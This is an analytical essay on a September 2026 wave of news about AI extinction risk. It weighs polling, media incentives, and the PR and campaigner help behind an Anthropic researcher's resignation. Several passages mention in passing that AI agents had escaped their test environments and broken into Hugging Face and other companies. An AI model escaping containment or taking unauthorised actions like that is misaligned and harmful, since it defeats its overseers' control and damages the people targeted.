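| 30 September 2026 (published) | They are somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

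The figures come from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but each pollster asked a different question. People may agree more readily that AI "could potentially threaten" humanity than that it will probably destroy it, so the wording might explain the entire increase.

Polls that repeated a question found less change. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39 percent of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Chance alone could produce a three-point rise in a poll of 1,277 people. Quinnipiac University found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. However,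 both questions were about AI in general. Fear of extinction may have risen more, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a faster change in a poll taken 18 to 21 September.

Even after weeks of stories about machines killing everyone, 52 percent of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll were more concerned about humans who use AI to do harm, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents acting by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same ranking in a poll from the middle of the month.

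### Did the coverage or the fear come first?

YouGov's first reading, 46 percent, came less than two weeks after the open letter of March 2023 put AI risk in the headlines. As with McCombs and Shaw's voters in Chapel Hill, the match between coverage and concern doesn't show whether the headlines frightened people or editors were responding to worries their readers already had. ChatGPT, which many people had just tried, could also have caused both the fear and the headlines, without either affecting the other.

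In Britain, the share of people who named AI as one of the likeliest causes of human extinction rose by 10 points between February 2022 and a poll taken around the time of the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) attributes the rise to "sensational claims" in newspapers. The timing fits, but ChatGPT was also released between the two polls and could have caused the rise as easily as the headlines.

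Later that year the British government held a summit on AI safety, and warnings about humanity's future returned to the front pages. According to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, only 18 percent of Britons said their first thought about AI was the risk to humanity's survival, while 50 percent thought of everyday matters such as jobs. These figures had barely changed since YouGov last asked. The earlier warnings may already have had their effect, or front pages may have less influence than critics think.

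Differences between American liberals and conservatives also suggest that coverage doesn't simply create fear. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals who worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. But in the 27-country count that ended in 2024, right-wing outlets gave existential risk a slightly larger share of their coverage than left-wing outlets did. The coverage may have changed since, but people also seem to interpret warnings according to what they already think of technology companies and the president.

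Weekly polls with the same wording, compared with weekly counts of extinction stories, would show more clearly which rises first. The stories can't have caused a rise in fear that came before them. If the stories came first, they might have caused the rise, but an event such as the Hugging Face break-in could also have caused both, with editors hearing about it before the public did.

An experiment can test whether extinction stories change what people worry about because the researcher decides who sees them. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines can increase fear of catastrophe a little. To study longer exposure, researchers could pay people to use a news app for a month, remove extinction stories for a randomly chosen half of them, and ask everyone about their worries again several weeks later.

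### How much audience demand explains

Polls support part of the audience demand explanation. In October 2025, a majority of Americans already thought AI would probably destroy humanity, so the September wave can't have created their fear. Editors could also tell that readers would care without hearing it from an owner. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. Newspapers also have a financial reason to give readers what they want, as Gentzkow and Shapiro found with political slant.

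Americans worry more about misinformation and privacy than about extinction. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41 percent of Americans were concerned about any technology ending the human race, while 84 percent were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83 percent about its effect on privacy. If editors simply followed their readers' worries, they would give more coverage to fake videos and data theft than to extinction.

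Warnings of extinction may not be the best way to alarm people, either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI grew more in response to nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. The team includes campaigners who want the public to mobilise, so they were looking for messages that lead to action, whereas a newspaper only needs people to read. Someone may worry about deepfakes every day and still be more curious about a claim that everyone will be dead in ten years.

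Polls mostly measure how worried people are, not how curious they are. News organisations could measure curiosity with their own traffic figures, by comparing how many people opened, finished and shared stories about extinction and stories about present harms in the same week. In headline experiments at Upworthy, words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks, so there is no reason to assume from those experiments that extinction stories would attract more interest.

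Audience demand also doesn't explain the timing well. About as many Americans were worried about extinction in April 2023 as in June 2025, and neither the fear nor the curiosity is likely to have appeared suddenly in the second week of September 2026. Public anxiety probably made the story bigger and kept it going longer after something else had started it.

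## Was the wave of extinction stories in September 2026 organised, or did events drive it?

The wave began on the evening of 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. Within a day, some conservative commentators were calling the resignation a publicity operation. They were partly right, since Coxon had given a newspaper the story in advance, campaigners on AI risk spread it within minutes, and a PR firm was reportedly booking interviews for him by the second day. But more senior people had been giving much the same warning since 2023 without getting a response on this scale.

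### From the resignation to the PR story

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a new model learns from large amounts of data. He first told his story to the *Wall Street Journal*, and the Greek newspaper To Vima republished the article in full. He said he did not want to take part in a race to build AI that improves itself, and that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". According to NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End*, he wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

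| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sunday 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls for a coordinated slowdown |
| Tuesday 8 September | The *Journal* publishes its exclusive in the evening, and Coxon posts on X |
| Wednesday 9 September | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agrees with Coxon, who gives interviews to Fox News and Axios |
| Thursday 10 September | Articles questioning Coxon's story and motives appear |
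| The following days | Dario Amodei and the heads of rival companies call for slower development |
| Thursday 24 September | The news site Pirate Wires reports that a PR firm has been helping Coxon |

The main post had more than 70 million views by the time PBS News Hour opened with the story on Wednesday evening. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), based on an interview that day, reported 115 million views, and the count later passed 170 million.

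Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Coxon's claim was slightly different. He described what his colleagues thought *could* happen by the "end of the decade", about four years away, and gave no probability, whereas Hubinger's estimate covers the years to 2036.

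Both men feared a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Neither thought existing chatbots could wipe out humanity. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon told CNN current models could probably do no worse than hack into something and damage infrastructure.

Anthropic had no immediate comment for the *Journal*. Amodei had already warned repeatedly about rogue AI and had signed the July statement about slowing development. Within days of Coxon's resignation, the heads of competing AI companies agreed that the technology had to slow down, which Newsit.gr's *Τζέικομπ Κόξον*, a Greek profile of him, calls a rare show of unity. Asianet Newsable reports that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for "pacing" the most advanced AI. Amodei therefore seems to have largely agreed with Coxon, although he stayed in the industry.

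Politicians reacted almost as fast. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours. In Britain, a former Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon when he invited colleagues to a private briefing on AI's dangers. But he and Representative Greg Casar had introduced their bill to ban superintelligence the week before, so the resignation can't have prompted it.

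### Who helped Coxon

Coxon clearly planned the announcement to some extent. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) points out that the *Journal* had the story before he posted. Its reporter had time to interview him and write an article. The Daily Wire, a conservative site that calls the whole affair "an op", says the article was published just before 8 p.m. Eastern time. How many minutes separated the article from his first post is disputed, but this matters little because the interview must have come before both.

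The early reposts also suggest preparation. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) names three people who reposted the announcement within 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. All three groups campaign or do research on AI risk. The 14th person to repost it was Max Nadeau, who works on grants for AI safety research at Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to the Tarbell Center. Townhall is hostile to these people, but reposts are public, so anyone can check the list.

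Coxon's account had hardly any followers before that evening, so the early sharers must have found him some other way, perhaps through the *Journal*'s article or because someone had told them to expect the post. Coxon's explanation fits the second possibility. He says he decided to leave by himself and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, and these people spread his statements, according to Newsit.gr. He also told the *Washington Post* that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help amplify the post, according to the conservative site RedState.

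Townhall's article also reports that in 2022 Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, one of Dustin Moskovitz's foundations. The scholarship shows that Coxon had a link to the AI safety movement long before he resigned, but it is much weaker evidence that Moskovitz was involved in the resignation. After receiving the money, Coxon spent three years making AI models more capable, which a donor worried about extinction would not normally pay for. He had also belonged to London's "rationalist" community, where AI risk is a common subject, so he could have picked up his opinions there.

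The most important evidence came out on 24 September, when Pirate Wires, which covers technology and politics, reported that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with Coxon. The reporter spoke to two people familiar with the matter and saw an email in which DEY. tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September. DEY. represents Eliezer Yudkowsky and has advised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded and Nate Soares runs. Its other clients include Timnit Gebru, who studies the present harms of AI, and several large foundations with no particular stake in the extinction debate.

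Pirate Wires made a stronger claim in its summary on X, which SmokingJoe (2026) copied to the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. It cited one source with direct knowledge, who said DEY. had booked interviews for Soares in advance, at times that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. If this is right, the firm knew about the announcement beforehand. RedState repeated the claim as fact, without mentioning that it came from a single anonymous source.

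Even advance knowledge of the resignation wouldn't show whose idea it was. Coxon could have decided to leave, asked an acquaintance for advice and been led to a publicist. Or a campaign group could have encouraged him to resign and paid for the publicity. To tell which happened, we would need to know when DEY. first spoke to Coxon and who paid for its work. Pirate Wires got no immediate reply from DEY. or Coxon.

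### Coxon's denials and the other disputes

On 9 September the Fox News host Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on going public as a whistleblower. "Not at all," Coxon replied. His later denial to the *Washington Post* was narrower. He said he hadn't worked with any organisations to promote the announcement *before* posting it. The blogger Althouse (2026), in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, noted that this didn't cover, for example, help from individuals or anything that happened after the post.

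The evidence about DEY. is compatible with the narrower denial if the firm started work on the morning of 9 September, the day to which RedState dates the email. But the evidence is hard to reconcile with "Not at all", because DEY. was trying to arrange an interview for Coxon on the same day he spoke to Baier. Perhaps he thought Baier was asking about the decision to resign, or perhaps he didn't want viewers to know about the help. Either way, the question was fair and his answer was misleading.

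Accounts also differ on how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. He told Axios it was four months. Jordan Schachtel, a commentator who has accused him of misleading the public, says it was less than two, citing a photograph of Coxon at a machine-learning conference on 8 July. Schachtel had earlier corrected himself on this question, then withdrew the correction. NDTV wrongly reported that Coxon spent three years at Anthropic, which is roughly his total at both companies.

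The answer affects how much Coxon could have seen inside Anthropic, but not his claim that he had no financial stake in the company. Employees have to stay six months before they own any of their shares, so he left with none on either account. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still owns shares in OpenAI, and could profit from them if extinction warnings really raise the value of AI companies. But he accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, so it seems unlikely that he was trying to promote it.

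Here is how the main claims stand:

| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon gave the *Journal* the story before he posted | The interview in the article | Documented |
| People who work on AI risk were among the first to share his post | Public reposts | Documented |
| A Moskovitz foundation gave him $20,000 in 2022 | Townhall's report of the scholarship | Reported, in a partisan article |
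| About ten people in a group chat helped spread the post | His own statement to the *Post* | Acknowledged |
| DEY. sought interviews for him by 9 September | An email and two anonymous sources | Reported, with good evidence |
| DEY. knew about the resignation in advance | One anonymous source | Unconfirmed |
| He worked at Anthropic for less than two months | A photograph, against his own account | Disputed |
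| Donors, Democrats or Anthropic planned the resignation | Links between the people involved | Inferred |

Most public accusations were versions of the claim in the last row. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center wrote on X that the announcement looked like the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. The *Washington Post* reported that people on the right were calling Coxon a plant "with little evidence". Althouse replied that "little" is more than none. That is true, but the evidence shows that people helped Coxon, which doesn't establish that anyone sent him.

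Musk treated the warning as a smear or a trap, according to the Arab News column *Democracy is in retreat and its adversaries on the rise*. In a reply evidently meant for Musk, Coxon wrote "I'm real and these are my real beliefs", and added that Musk could have asked xAI's researchers about him if Musk hadn't fired them. Sanders responded by quoting Musk, who had said in 2018 that AI was "far more dangerous than nukes", and in 2025 that the chance of killer robots annihilating everyone was 10 to 20 percent. Sanders asked whether Musk's billions of dollars of investment in AI had changed his mind.

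Musk had another interest, because one of his companies sells computing power to Anthropic and would lose business if Anthropic trained fewer models. His suspicion could still be right, and his own call for "pacing" suggests that he still shared some of Coxon's fear. Before Musk, David Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that suited it. Anyone who applies this theory to Coxon has to explain why Anthropic would choose an employee who announced that the company was not acting responsibly.

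### What had already happened by 8 September

Coxon attributed the response to timing. He told WIRED that his statement stood out from many similar ones because AI agents had recently been escaping from their test environments, as Pearl reports. The break-in at Hugging Face was the best-known case, and it gave people something concrete to picture. Fortune (2026) makes the same argument, adding that the agents had done things that would be crimes if a human were involved.

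A lot of AI news also came out in the days just before the resignation. OpenAI told reporters that its latest model amounted to artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks. Altman told officials from the Group of 20 countries that something would go very wrong with cybersecurity unless people acted urgently. Then, two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising this quickly. Coxon's publicists, if he already had any, could have chosen the resignation date to take advantage of this news, but they couldn't have made Pachocki write his warning.

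Lichtenberg emphasises a change in politics. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 percent of respondents disagreed that it was good to build data centres rapidly, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity rates. In two other polls, at least 71 percent opposed having a data centre near them. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. Many of these people already believed that the AI companies were behaving recklessly when an engineer said so.

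We shouldn't make too much of this, because a person who objects to a higher electricity bill doesn't necessarily fear extinction. But she may be more willing than before to believe bad things about AI companies, and a senator who has heard from hundreds of people like her risks less by agreeing with Coxon.

Public support from Coxon's former colleagues may have mattered most. After Hubinger, two more safety researchers at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported the account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Scientists at OpenAI also backed the warning, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board on 9 September, wrote that without better alignment, people would probably lose control of a superintelligence permanently, and that most people could then die.

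ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, written for PR professionals, argues that the current employees who said Coxon was right were a bigger problem for Anthropic than Coxon himself. A company can usually suggest that one unhappy former employee misunderstood what he saw, but this is much harder when people who still work there agree with him.

Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post, which came weeks before Anthropic's share sale, as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing. A blunder or simple candour seems more likely, because investors have little reason to pay more for a company that doesn't know how it will control its own technology.

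### Why earlier warnings stayed small

If publicity were the main cause, earlier warnings with good publicity should have done nearly as well as Coxon's. Lichtenberg's figures allow a rough comparison. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, his post saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" got 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" got about 1 million in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days, although he was less senior than Leike and almost unknown.

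The July statement by employees of AI companies is an even better comparison, because collecting more than a thousand signatures must have taken organisation. It still caused much less alarm than one resignation.

Arranged publicity is also normal. In *The risky PR play of Eric Watson and Chris Liddell* (2021), the New Zealand business journalist Smellie describes how a PR agency offered him an interview with Watson, a businessman in prison for contempt of court. The talks soon turned to the size of his publication's audience. Two rival publishers ran "exclusive" interviews with Watson on the same weekend. Smellie writes that all journalists accept this process as "inevitable and often fantastically useful", though they seldom tell their readers about it.

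Someone who sincerely thinks everyone may die has an especially good reason to want publicity, so if Coxon believed his warning, it would have been odd for him to rely on a few dozen followers to spread it. A fraud would also have wanted the group chat and the publicist, so they don't show whether he was sincere. But they are relevant to whether the response was spontaneous, and readers who thought they were watching one employee protest without help were mistaken.

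In a simple model, a good launch can do little by itself. Suppose Coxon's friends bring his post its first 500,000 views, and every 1,000 views lead to reposts that bring another 900. The first 500,000 views then lead to 450,000 more, followed by another 405,000, and the total eventually reaches 5 million. The other rows change one number at a time.

| Views from the launch | Further views per 1,000 views | Total views |
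|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 900 | 5 million |
| 1,000,000 | 900 | 10 million |
| 500,000 | 997 | about 167 million |

Doubling the size of the launch only doubles the total, while raising people's willingness to pass the post on by about a tenth multiplies it by 33. These numbers are invented, and real posts don't spread at a constant rate. Organisers mostly control the size of the launch. They can slightly affect people's willingness to pass the post on, for instance by getting a senator to share it, but that willingness depends mostly on how frightening, believable and timely the audience finds the message.

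Lichtenberg offers a less flattering explanation for a high rate of sharing, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. Something trivial, such as which accounts shared a post first, can set off a cascade. The early reposts therefore matter more than a count of shares among friends would suggest, because a few well-placed people, rather than Sharma's friends, might have started the cascade. Cascades spread true and false claims equally well, so the size of the response isn't evidence about the danger.

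Publicists have even less influence over what happens abroad. Once the *Journal* had published, To Vima could carry its article in Greece without DEY. contacting anyone. An Associated Press report by Huamani (2026) likewise appeared on Fortune's website. One well-placed exclusive can therefore spread widely through ordinary arrangements between news organisations. But booking interviews doesn't explain why British politicians proposed new laws, why King Charles spoke of a possible existential risk, or why China responded by accusing American executives of scaremongering.

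### How each explanation did

Media owners seem to have had little influence over this episode. Coxon's post spread on Musk's platform and kept spreading after Musk, one of Coxon's most prominent critics, attacked it. The *Journal* broke a story in which a former employee accused OpenAI of recklessness, even though the paper's owner, News Corp, has a large licensing deal with OpenAI. An owner could have reasons to allow this, such as attracting readers, but we would not expect it if owners were protecting their investments. There is also no sign that any of them ordered the coverage.

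If elite control by AI companies explained the coverage, we would expect insiders to talk about extinction just before a big share sale, and they did. We would also expect the companies to keep the message flattering, but it was mixed. Coxon said Anthropic understood the stakes and that he hadn't seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, but he also said it was acting irresponsibly, and Hubinger said it had no plan. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang promoted a different message, arguing against a broad slowdown.

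The version that blames donors and campaigners fits the evidence better. If it were right, we would expect familiar names among the first people to share the post and a publicist who already worked for the movement, and both turned up. It explains the movement's earlier failures less well. These donors had been paying for research, journalism and campaigns for years, and some of the same campaigners were already famous in AI circles when Sharma's warning quickly faded. Their help probably made the story spread faster at first, but they had never been able to produce a wave like this at will.

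Newsroom habits explain why a resignation got more coverage than a statement with a thousand signatures, and why other outlets followed so quickly. On Wednesday evening PBS discussed the resignation with Amrith Ramkumar, the reporter who had written the *Journal*'s exclusive, so viewers heard the same account from him a day later. But newsroom habits don't explain why Sharma's resignation in February got less coverage, since he left the same company with an equally dramatic warning and editors had the same tastes then.

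Only the explanation from expert opinion and events predicted that informed people would back Coxon in public despite some harm to their employers. It also explains at least part of the difference between February and September, because AI agents broke into real companies in between. Its weakness is that Coxon revealed almost nothing. Pearl was astonished by the size of the reaction to "not-at-all breaking news", and Coxon acknowledged that he wasn't disclosing a secret about what AI leaders believe. If journalists were simply reporting new evidence, the largest wave should have come in July.

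Audience demand fits how quickly the stories were shared, and hostility to data centres helps explain why so many people were ready to listen. But according to the polls Lichtenberg cites, opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, months before the wave, so demand alone doesn't explain why the wave came in September.

Sceptical coverage spread at the same time as the warning, which counts against the idea that a single group controlled the news. By 10 September, Pearl was calling Coxon a "doomlord" on Gizmodo, Fortune had published a critical article, and Townhall was questioning Coxon's motives. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Two weeks later, Pirate Wires' investigation got attention in other outlets. Nobody has counted these articles, so we don't know what share of the coverage was sceptical. Critics such as Ball thought television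 carried far too little sceptical coverage.

Much of the scepticism was about Coxon rather than his argument. Townhall conceded that its findings didn't necessarily disprove anything he had said. Pirate Wires didn't challenge his claims about AI, and the Daily Wire wrote that people should take the concerns seriously, though it was certain the affair was an operation. These articles covered in detail who had shared a post in its first 15 minutes but said very little about whether a self-improving AI could be controlled.
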